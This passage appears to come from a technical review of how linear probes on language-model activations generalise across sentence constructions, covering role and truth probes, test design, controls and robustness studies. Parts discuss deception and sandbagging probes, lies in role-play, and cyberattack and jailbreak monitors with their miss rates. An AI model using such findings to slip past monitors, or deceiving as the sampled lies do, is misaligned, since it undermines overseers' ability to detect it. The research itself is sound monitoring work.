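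Some variants of the task changed the form of the assignments. In one, a later instruction overwrites an earlier pairing, and in another, a pairing holds only inside a stated part of the prompt. On the trials that the model got wrong in these variants, the probe was about as accurate as guessing among the action words in the prompt. But the variants also change what the model has to work out, so they don't show that the wording caused the drop.

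### When the training labels cannot settle the answer

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, used a probe on pairs of sentences that its training labels treat as identical. The probe, by Hewitt and Manning, measures how far apart two words are in the structure of a sentence. It learns a matrix B and computes a squared distance between the activations hᵢ and hⱼ of two words:

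d² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

Training adjusts B so that d² matches the number of steps between the words in a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. In both "They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him", there are two steps from "they" to "annoy" and three from "they" to "him". If the probe reproduced only its training labels, its distances should be the same for both sentences.

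Generative syntax, a family of theories in which sentences can have unspoken parts, gives "wanted" a larger clause than "seemed" and so puts "they" further from "annoy". Kennedy tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 on 33,120 sentences built from six verbs like "wanted" and six like "seemed". For content words such as "annoy", the distances differed in the direction the theory predicts. The results for "to" fit the prediction less well.

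Kennedy takes this as evidence that the models represent structure that dependency trees leave out. A simpler explanation is that the verbs differ in meaning or frequency, which could affect the distances when there are only six verbs of each type. For example, "wanted" describes its subject's state of mind, unlike "seemed". Either way, the study doesn't measure whether the probe transfers accurately. Any difference between the two sentences counts as an error under the probe's training labels, even if it reflects a real distinction in generative syntax. Deciding whether a changed output on a new construction is a mistake therefore requires first deciding what the correct output would be.

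### Which changes do the damage?

Much of this evidence fits the idea that a probe fails when a cue that matched the label in training stops matching it. New vocabulary, new distracting prose and a lead-in such as "To be precise," leave most cues in place, and the probes' performance dropped little. The move from TruthfulQA to HaluEval seems to reverse a cue, as negation does, and the AUROC can fall well below 0.5 in both cases. In passives, the grammatical subject no longer has the role in the event that it has in actives, and some classifiers trained on actives follow subjecthood while others follow the role. Zolfaghari's near-chance scores on paraphrases would be the main exception if rewording alone had caused them. The idea doesn't cover typos, which reduce the information that even a newly trained probe can extract.

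This pattern is based on very few true changes of construction. Only one of Haller and colleagues' alterations, the Yoda word order, rearranges a statement within the same language without changing its truth, and they trained their probes on it. None of these studies trained a truth probe on plain statements and tested it on clefts such as "It is India that the city of Bhopal is in." The two-feature equation predicts no inversion for clefts, because they keep the statement's truth and the association between city and country. But clefts end in a different word, which could shift every score at the final token past the threshold. Neither paraphrase study would have revealed such a shift, because neither reports the probe's confidence on reworded text.

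For grammatical role, the important missing experiment is to train a probe only on active sentences and test it on other constructions in a current model. Passives are the obvious choice, but they both put the patient first and add "by". Clefts and relative clauses can separate these effects. "It was the doctor who treated the lawyer" keeps the agent first, while "It was the lawyer who the doctor treated" puts the patient first without adding "by". A probe that takes the first noun to be the agent would be right about the first sentence and wrong about the second, even though both describe the same event.

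## How can a reader be tested across constructions?

Several of the tests described so far changed the topic or the dataset along with the construction, so nobody can tell which change made the probe fail. In a cleaner test, a researcher describes the same events in several constructions, trains a probe on each construction and tests it on all the others. The example here is a linear probe that reads the final token of a sentence and predicts whether the doctor is the agent. The steps are the same for a truth probe, but the constructions are negation and changes of word order.

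### Writing the sentences

The researcher first writes minimal-pair families. These are sets of sentences with the same people and the same verb that differ only in construction and in who does what. One family could look like this:

| Construction | The doctor is the agent | The doctor is the patient | Named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The doctor treated the lawyer. | The lawyer treated the doctor. | agent |
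| Passive | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient |
| Subject cleft | It was the doctor who treated the lawyer. | It was the lawyer who treated the doctor. | agent |
| Object cleft | It was the lawyer who the doctor treated. | It was the doctor who the lawyer treated. | patient |

Half of the labels in each construction are positive. The object cleft puts the patient first without adding "by", which helps separate the effect of word order from that of the passive form.

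The other families keep the doctor but change the verb and the other person. If the label referred to the doctor in one family and the driver in the next, a probe at the final token would have no input indicating which person the label referred to. The same problem arose with Dawlah and colleagues' held-out nouns. But the result applies only to doctors until the researcher repeats the test with other people.

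Each family must go entirely into either the training set or the test set. If the training set contains "The doctor treated the lawyer" and the test set contains its passive, the probe may score better because this lawyer and this verb were in its training data. Dawlah and colleagues use a stricter rule, keeping every sentence about a pair of people out of the training data when they test on that pair.

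Plausibility is another possible cue, since doctors treat lawyers more often than lawyers treat doctors. Verbs such as "greeted" or "thanked", which are equally plausible in both directions, reduce this cue. *Probes and Validity*, an online note on probing, describes a more drastic control that replaces the content words with invented ones. If the probe's score then drops sharply, the probe may have relied on plausibility rather than syntax, or the language model may handle invented words poorly.

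### Checking the language model

A probe cannot read a role that the language model never computed, so the researcher should test the model on each construction before testing the probe. Dawlah and colleagues do this by asking the model who treated someone and comparing the probabilities of "doctor" and "lawyer". *ROLECUE* uses a question with two options, A and B, and repeats it with the options swapped, so that a preference for the letter A isn't mistaken for knowledge of the role.

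*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* gives a reason to run this check. The researchers fine-tuned six kinds of language model, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, on active sentences with the invented verb "blorked". They then tested whether the models put the right nouns in the right places in passives. In one experiment, white things blorked red things, as in "The egg has always blorked the tomato", a pattern that matches no existing English verb. In the other, buildings blorked vehicles. All the models were less accurate on passives than on actives in both experiments, but the 40 people in each experiment showed no reliable difference.

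Two of the ten training templates were clefts that put the object first, so the models could not simply have learned that the subject comes first. Meaning seems to have mattered more than word order. When the made-up verb "blork" described something people do to beverages, as "drink" does, BERT did about equally well on active and passive sentences, and Llama 3.2 1B did better on passives.

The result shows that a model can succeed on actives and still fail on passives. It doesn't show that a current model misinterprets "was treated by", because these models are small and had only just learned the verb. If the model often fails on a construction, a low probe score there may not be due to the probe. The researcher can report the probe's scores separately for sentences the model got right and wrong, or drop the verbs the model fails on. The researcher should make this choice before looking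 at the probe's scores.

### Training on each construction and testing on every other

Suppose there are 100 families, which gives 200 sentences per construction. The researcher divides the families into five groups of 20, trains a probe on the active sentences of four groups, and tests it on the fifth group in all four constructions. Repeating this for every group and every training construction gives a matrix of results. Outputs from different probes are not on the same scale, so the researcher computes the AUROC within each group and averages the five values.

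All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Trained on | Active | Passive | Subject cleft | Object cleft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Passive | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Subject cleft | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Object cleft | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| The three other constructions | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

In the first four rows, the diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the refits, probes trained and tested on the same construction but on different families. The other cells in these rows measure transfer.

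A rule that always picks the first-named person as the agent would score 1, 0, 1 and 0 across the top row. The probe trained on actives scores close to this, at 0.99, 0.08, 0.97 and 0.21. Probes also transfer well between passives and object clefts, which both name the patient first. The matrix therefore suggests that word order caused the failure. If the word "by" had caused it, the active probe would have done badly on passives but well on object clefts.

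The probe trained on active sentences and tested on passive ones has an AUROC of 0.08, so its ranking is inverted. A passive sentence with the doctor as agent scores higher than one with the doctor as patient in only 8 of 100 random pairs.

Suppose the probe classifies 24 of the 200 passives correctly, an accuracy of 12%, using the 0.5 threshold from training. The researcher should keep this threshold fixed, because a user without labelled passives could not adjust it.

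When the probe misclassifies any of the other 176 sentences, its confidence in the wrong verdict averages 94%. A cascade that accepts every verdict with more than 85% confidence would accept most of these errors without a second check.

If the probe is on average 80% confident in its 24 correct verdicts, its mean confidence over all 200 passives is 92%, which is 80 percentage points above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error is also 0.80 if it is overconfident at every level of confidence. The researcher should report all four measures, since AUROC alone can't reveal a shifted threshold and accuracy alone can't distinguish the three failures described earlier.

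The linear probe refit on passives has an AUROC of 0.98, so role can be decoded almost perfectly from passives at the same layer and token. The active probe therefore fails because of the direction it learned. Without the refit, its failure could also mean that the activations of passives carry no usable information about role.

### How certain are the numbers?

The two passives in a family share their words, so they are not independent observations. To compute an interval, the researcher should therefore resample whole families, as Dawlah and colleagues do. The researcher draws 100 families at random with replacement, keeps all the sentences of each, and recomputes the AUROC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, for example 0.05 to 0.12. With twelve transfer cells in a matrix, a striking value is also more likely to appear by chance than with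 one. Dawlah and colleagues correct their significance tests for the number of constructions and word pairs.

The researcher can also compare the transferred probe's weights with the refit's. The ordinary cosine similarity between them can mislead, because it treats all directions alike even if activations vary much more along some than along others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead. For weights w₁ and w₂ and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, this is

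w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

which equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test sentences. In simulations, it predicted how well a probe performs on data from another distribution. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that a single straight line relates it closely to AUROC across tasks, as long as a linear probe can separate the classes very well in each.

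The Mahalanobis similarity can be strongly negative even when the weights are almost perpendicular, which could explain Cho and colleagues' inversion on HaluEval. However, computing it requires a refit with labels in the new construction, so it helps to diagnose a failure but doesn't replace the test.

### Leaving one construction out

To get the 0.91 in the last row of the matrix, the researcher trains a probe on actives, subject clefts and object clefts together and tests it on passives. The probe puts the two kinds of passive in the right order in 91 of 100 pairs. This shows that a direction learned from other constructions also works for passives, whereas the refit shows only that some direction does.

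Leaving passives out of the training set lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.91. For a fair comparison, all the probes should train on the same number of sentences, so a probe trained on three constructions should use only a third of the sentences from each.

The researcher still has to check accuracy at the frozen threshold. If the new construction shifts all the scores upwards, a probe can have an AUROC of 0.91 and still classify nearly every passive sentence as "doctor is the agent".

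*Latent Undertow* (2026) applies the same method to whole datasets. It held out each of 29 datasets in turn, trained probes on the other 28 and measured accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5. It could compute an AUROC for only seven of them. The other 22 contained only one class, so no score could distinguish an inverted probe from one with a badly placed threshold. The families above avoid this problem because each construction contains both labels in equal numbers.

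An activation oracle needs a different procedure, since retraining it for every row of the matrix would take a lot of compute. A researcher can test an existing oracle on every column by asking it the same question about the activations from each construction. The difference between its logits for "doctor" and "lawyer" can serve as the score. But without knowing which constructions were in the oracle's training data, the researcher can't call the result transfer.

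### Controls

The simplest control is to train on shuffled labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences instead of between single positions, which preserves the structure within each sequence. Over ten permutations, the control probes stayed at the baseline. On a task with a baseline of 0.5, their accuracy averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. For sentence families, the researcher can toss a coin for each family and, on heads, swap the labels "agent" and "patient" in all eight sentences. The AUROC on held-out families should then be close to 0.5 in every cell. If it is clearly higher, something has probably leaked from the training set into the test set.

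A second control measures how easily a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes that label each word with its part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, and the word kept this label in every sentence. Grammar is no help with these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They report these results for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

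| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Same, with 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe at the real task but more than 20 points better at memorising arbitrary labels. Its high score is therefore weaker evidence about the language model than the linear probe's score. A much smaller hidden layer helped, but dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, did not.

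Judging probes by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because they can identify individual words more easily there.

In the doctor example, the researcher could randomly label each verb "agent" or "patient" and give all its sentences that label. The test families must then contain verbs from the training set, since a new verb's random label is unpredictable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different cue, the position of an activation in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles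 the real labels within each position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than the within-position control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have detected more than position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels, conflicts with other evidence. Its method reads a property through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. Control tasks are based on the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, though the language model's representations may make such labels easier to learn.

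Neither control detects the first-noun shortcut, which shows up only in the transfer cells of the matrix. A linear probe that has learned word order from actives can be highly selective and drop to chance on shuffled labels, yet still get every passive backwards.

The researcher should also run two baselines that need no activations: the first-noun rule and a bag-of-words classifier, which receives the words of a sentence without their order. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor" contain the same words, so the classifier must give them the same score, and in complete families its AUROC within each pair is exactly 0.5. A higher value means there is a mistake in the sentences, such as a verb that occurs in only one direction. The bag-of-words baseline is more informative for truth probes, because true and false statements usually contain different words.

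### A test with five degrees of shift

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, the broadest recent evaluation of probes under distribution shift, covers more than 2,000 probes trained to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. Each probe was trained on 1,800 examples and tested on question answering or summarisation. Across five settings, the training data differed more and more from the test data.

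They scored the probes with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, they discard a model's answers one by one, starting with those the probe considers least reliable, and track the average correctness of the rest. The area under this curve, AUC, gives

PRR = (AUC_probe − AUC_random) / (AUC_perfect − AUC_random).

A PRR of 1 means the probe ranks the answers perfectly, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means it tends to discard the better answers first. The table shows the average PRR on three question-answering datasets with short answers. The language model is Llama-3.1-8B, and the probe is Azaria and Mitchell's neural network.

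| Training data | Probe on middle layer | Probe on final layer |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The two probes perform similarly when the training and test data match, but the final-layer probe loses much more under the larger shifts. The probability the language model assigns to its own answer needs no training and has a PRR of 0.57 on these datasets. It beats both probes in every setting except the first, where only the middle-layer probe does better. On tasks with long answers, the middle-layer probe drops from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and the model's own probability is useless too.

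A probe's results depend on more than how close its training data is to the test data. Training the middle-layer probe on three summarisation datasets gave better results than training it on one question-answering dataset, even though summarisation differs from the test task. The variety of the training data may have helped, but the final-layer probe showed no such advantage, and the datasets differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove it.

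The evaluation also includes the refits discussed earlier, which could still do well where transferred probes failed, though the strength of this evidence varies between datasets. The researchers fitted a two-dimensional regression and measured the rank correlation between its predictions and the answers' correctness scores. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the correlation was 0.54 after training on the same dataset and 0.27 after training on summarisation. On PubmedQA, a medical dataset with long answers, it was −0.09 after training on summarisation and only 0.35 after refitting on PubmedQA itself. Much of the information about correctness may be hard to read on PubmedQA even with matching training data.

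A single training run can wrongly suggest an inversion. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the final-layer probe had a PRR of −0.33 in one run after training on three summarisation datasets. The average over five random seeds was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the apparent inversion came largely from one unlucky run. Resampling sentence families would not have revealed this, because it leaves the trained probe unchanged. The researcher also needs to train with several seeds.

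None of the five settings isolates construction. The researchers acknowledge that changing the task usually changes the topic and difficulty too, and that answer length also varies. In their survey of earlier work, 54% of the papers tested only one type of shift.

### A test of consistency between opposite statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) introduces a test for probes trained with Contrast-Consistent Search. The test pairs safe statements with harmful ones and adds "Yes" or "No" to each, which gives four inputs per pair. If a probe accepts "Yes" after the safe statement, it should also accept "No" after the harmful one.

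Call the probe's outputs s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. Their two measures are

Polar Consistency = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] · sign(s⁺ − h⁺) · sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

Contradiction Index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻.

Polar Consistency is close to 0 when outputs that should match do match. It becomes negative when the "Yes" inputs favour one statement and the "No" inputs favour the other. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first three rows below are simulated examples by Sadiekh and colleagues, and the last two follow from the formulas:

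| Behaviour of the probe | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Tends to accept both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Outputs 0.5 for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
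| Accepts whichever statement has no "not" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that consistently favours the harmful statement scores almost the same as one that favours the safe statement, and a probe that detects only the word "not" gets perfect scores on both measures. Consistency therefore doesn't show which statement a probe favours or why. Sadiekh and colleagues also report accuracy, which reveals the "not" detector. That probe would be right only about 53% of the time, because "not" is about equally common in the safe and harmful statements of their negation dataset.

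They tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters on two main datasets. One contains 625 pairs that differ by a negation, and the other mixes negations with independently worded opposites. In the larger models, the average difference between the two datasets was only 0.030 for Polar Consistency and 0.073 for the Contradiction Index. When they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", the differences rose to 0.274 and 0.322. The results seem to depend on the meaning of "not" rather than on the presence of an extra word, though a strange string may also disturb the activations in other ways.

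In the larger models, the median Contradiction Index was 0.410 for probes with at least 0.75 accuracy. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would score 0.50, which isn't much higher, so even the accurate probes were not very consistent. The study also trained its probes on both members of each pair, so it tests whether a probe treats opposites coherently. This is closer to a refit than to a transfer from one polarity to the other.

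Consistency checks need no labels for truth or role. The researcher only has to know which sentences agree and which conflict. In the doctor example, comparing "The doctor treated the lawyer" with "The lawyer was treated by the doctor" would reveal the inversion, because the two sentences mean the same but get very different scores. It wouldn't show which score is wrong. Comparing the two passives would not reveal the inversion, because the probe gives them opposite scores, as it should for sentences that conflict.

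### Mistakes that hide the failure

Researchers can make a probe look more robust than it is by choosing the layer that scores best on the test construction. Poulis and colleagues' truth probes, for example, get negated statements backwards in some layers but not in others. A researcher who tries every layer on negated statements and reports the best one has used labels that a real user might not have. Researchers should choose the layer and the penalty on held-out families of the training constructions, or fix both in advance, and then report the transfer scores for all layers.

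A negative result is more convincing when researchers choose the training settings using the construction they are testing. In the experiments with "blorked", the researchers used passive sentences to choose the settings and to decide when to stop training. Most of the models still did worse on passives than on actives, even though this procedure favoured passives.

Another mistake is to fold the AUROC, which means replacing every value a below 0.5 with 1 − a. In the example, this turns the 0.08 for active to passive into 0.92, which looks like successful transfer. But the probe as trained is wrong about most passives, so a report should give the original value.

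Averaging over constructions can hide just as much. In the invented matrix, four of the twelve transfer cells have an AUROC of at least 0.88, and the other eight are at most 0.24. Their average is 0.42, which suggests a probe slightly worse than chance. If the researcher folds the values before averaging, the average becomes 0.87 and the inversions disappear completely.

*Latent Undertow* shows how an average can hide differences between datasets. More complex probes generally ranked higher overall, but on InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents, the linear probe caught the largest share of attacks and MultiMax, a more complex probe, caught the smallest. The paper's overall accuracy weights every example equally, so large datasets count for more than small ones. Similarly, if a test set is mostly active sentences, a probe can fail on every passive and still have a high average.

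## How can a reader be made to hold up on new constructions?

When a probe trained on active sentences fails on passive ones, the obvious remedy is to add passives to its training data. Marks and Tegmark tried a similar remedy on truth probes in 2023. They trained probes on statements about cities, with and without their negations, and on comparisons of the form "x is larger than y", with and without "x is smaller than y". Then they measured accuracy on their other sets of true and false statements.

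Adding the negated statements works because it removes the misleading signal. In the two-direction equation, a true affirmative statement contributes t_G + t_P to the average of the true statements, and a true negated one contributes t_G − t_P. With equal numbers of both, t_P cancels out, and the difference between the true and false averages points along t_G alone.

A few negated statements are not enough, however. If their share of the training set is s, the difference of averages points along t_G + (1 − 2s)t_P. When t_P is 1.5 times as long as t_G and at right angles to it, this direction ranks false negated statements above true ones until s exceeds about 28%. A logistic probe may need fewer, because it gives less weight to directions along which statements with the same label vary.

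In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, adding opposite statements to the training data improved average accuracy on new datasets for both cities and number comparisons. For cities, most of the gain came from negated statements about Spanish words, so the probe had mainly learned to handle "not". The gain from adding "smaller than" is more surprising, since number comparisons look nothing like most of the test sentences. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on both kinds of comparison correctly classified more than 95% of plain statements about the meanings of Spanish words with each of three training methods.

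More accurate probes did not always find directions that had a larger effect on the language model. When Marks and Tegmark added the difference-of-averages direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations, the direction from training on "larger than" alone had an effect of 0.71 on the scale from 0 to 1 described earlier. The direction from training on both comparisons had an effect of only 0.26, although probes trained on both classified the Spanish statements more accurately. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why the difference of averages did poorly in the 70B model after training on cities and their negations.

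Later researchers adopted the paired training and found limits to it. Von Klinski and colleagues include a logistic probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. The training statements had no chat formatting, and the probe can struggle in chat settings. Choosing another layer sometimes removes the inversion without new data. Poulis and colleagues found this in the middle layers of their model, but their result also concerned only negation.

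### A separate direction for polarity

Paired training cancels t_P but leaves another problem, the common shift that "not" can cause in all negated scores. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that corrects for this shift, which they call TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It takes four steps:

1. Estimate t_G by least squares from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
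2. Fit a logistic regression that separates affirmative from negated statements, whether true or false. Its weights give a polarity direction, d.
3. Reduce each activation a to two numbers, t_G·a and d·a.
4. Fit a logistic regression for truth on these two numbers.

The result is a logit of the form

z = β₁(t_G·a) + β₂(d·a) + b.

The first term separates true from false statements, and the second moves the threshold according to polarity. Since d·a is computed from the activation, the user does not need to know which construction a statement has, whereas with Platt scaling they would. TTPD does not use t_P, which is a different direction from d. Bürger and colleagues note that a classifier that also used t_P could be much more accurate for Gemma-7B.

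They compared TTPD with ordinary logistic regression on LLaMA3-8B. Both methods trained on the same balanced mix of affirmative and negated English statements.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about a new topic | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| "x is larger than y" | 98% | 90% |
| "x is smaller than y" | 99% | 92% |
| Answers given in role-play | 93.8% | 79% |

TTPD had no advantage on new topics in familiar constructions, so balanced data was enough there. It did better on the less familiar material. It also outperformed logistic regression on statements joined by "and" or "or", and was only a few percentage points less accurate on German translations than on the English originals.

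The role-play test is the furthest from the training data. The model plays, for example, an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and the classifier has to tell lies from honest answers. Bürger and colleagues scored 49 clear lies and 55 clear honest answers. In a breakdown by category, logistic regression identified only 57% of the lies, and this figure varied greatly between training samples. A difference of averages with a fitted threshold reached 90.5% on the whole test, close to TTPD's 93.8%. On balanced data, the difference of averages nearly coincides with t_G, so TTPD's advantage probably comes more from how it finds the truth direction than from the polarity term.

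TTPD's remaining errors come mostly from shifted thresholds, which are easier to repair than a wrong direction. In the role-play test, the scores along t_G separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly (AUROC about 1.00), yet TTPD misclassifies about eight answers, nearly all of them lies. All of its roughly 200 errors on statements about cities are false statements that it classifies as true. Logistic regression more often gets the direction wrong, and its AUROC on the role-play answers is about 0.86.

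To use this method for grammatical role, a researcher would estimate one direction for role and another for voice from a balanced set of active and passive sentences. The researcher must know in advance which nuisance variable to model, and must label it in the training data. A voice direction learned from actives and passives may not correct the threshold for clefts.

### Training on many kinds of truth

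A researcher who can't list every misleading cue can train the probe on many kinds of text, so that few such cues match the label in all of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical claims.

The study adds two sets of lies. In the sycophantic set, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the expectation-inverted set, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as a lie. Three existing honesty tests cover insider trading, role-play and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

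Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples from its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement transferred well to the other four and to some of the honesty tests, but they were close to chance, at about 0.55, on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of statement.

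The training labels probably explain much of this inversion. If true statements are labeled as lies in training, a probe that has learned to detect truth will score true statements as lies elsewhere.

One probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. So there is a direction that works across all these domains, though most of the failing probes did not learn it. This direction can't track only whether a statement is true, because truth alone gives the wrong label in the expectation-inverted set.

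### Why the next domain can still fail

The researchers behind this result recommend training on very diverse data but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed". Many weight vectors usually fit all the training domains, and minimising the loss cannot identify which one will also work in a domain outside the training data. For example, a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about familiar facts may still track what is widely believed, and so misclassify true statements that most people reject.

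In the leave-one-out test in *Latent Undertow*, probes trained on 28 datasets lost some accuracy on the 29th. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.998 on data like its training data, but 0.918 on the held-out datasets that contained both labels.

An average can also combine a success and a failure. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five deception probes and tested them on two new datasets. On the first, AI Liar, four of the five had an AUROC above 0.95. On the second, a role-play dataset, the best probe reached 0.706. In both AI Liar and the training data, honest and deceptive samples contain identical answers and differ only in the instructions before them. In the role-play data, the answers themselves are deceptive. A researcher who tested only on AI Liar would have concluded that the probes generalise. Another probe,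 trained on a 70-billion-parameter model, reached 0.964 on the role-play data, so the size of the language model may also matter.

Adding targeted variety to the training data can help with little effort when a researcher knows what will change. Jayabahu cites Kumar's finding that, under standard training, a change of style alone reduced probes on 27-billion-parameter models to chance. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), Kumar added four stylistic variants to the training data, and the resulting probes generalised to styles they had not trained on. But some of the probes in that study detected that the model was under deceptive instructions, whether or not it went on to deceive. Training on more styles makes a probe less sensitive to style but does not determine which property it detects.

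Training data that is broad enough for one language model may not be for its successor. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on non-ethical statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Fine-tuning had moved the models' representations of sycophantic lying further from those of other kinds of falsehood. Developers who fine-tune a model therefore need to retrain the probe and repeat the transfer tests.

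### Longer prompts and conversations in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem. They trained most of their cyberattack probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but a prompt in real use may contain whole code repositories and run to about a million tokens, with the request somewhere inside.

A probe that averages over tokens dilutes such a request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 50 tokens makes up one part in 18,000 of the average. Kramár and colleagues therefore changed how the probe combines its token scores:

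- An attention probe learns which tokens should count most and takes a weighted average over the whole prompt.
- MultiMax uses several scoring units, called heads. It takes each head's highest score on any token and adds these up.
- The rolling-means probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

The next table shows errors at thresholds chosen on short prompts. The harmless conversations are about cybersecurity, which makes them hard to distinguish from attacks.

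| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
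| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

MultiMax catches nearly every long attack but raises more false alarms, because a longer prompt has more tokens that could score highly by accident in each head. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The rolling-means probe removes most of these false alarms by requiring several neighbouring tokens to score highly. It performs almost as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train.

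The probes did worse on conversations than on long prompts, even though the training data included conversations. The rolling-means probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns. One variant of MultiMax missed only 2.7% of them but flagged 70% of the harmless conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable probe design and diverse training data. They also conclude that their methods do not fully solve the problem for conversations or for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

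For a probe to hold up on new sentence constructions, the variety of its training data probably matters more than its design. The rolling-means probe addresses dilution of the signal, but the signal is no more diluted in a passive sentence than in an active one. If the underlying scores confuse agent and patient, taking the highest ten-token average will not correct them.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar sentences

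Instead of trying to read every construction, a system can abstain when an activation looks unlike the training data. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the average training activation and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training activations. The inverse Σ⁻¹ makes a step count for more in directions along which the training activations hardly vary. Adding "not" might move an activation far at right angles to the probe's weights, which would leave the logit unchanged but increase D.

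*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for unsafe prompts, measures a prompt's distance from the average safe activation and from the average unsafe one, and flags the prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a single average, so it needs no labels, and adds a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ. Without such a correction, Σ has no inverse when activations have 4,096 numbers and there are a thousand training sentences.

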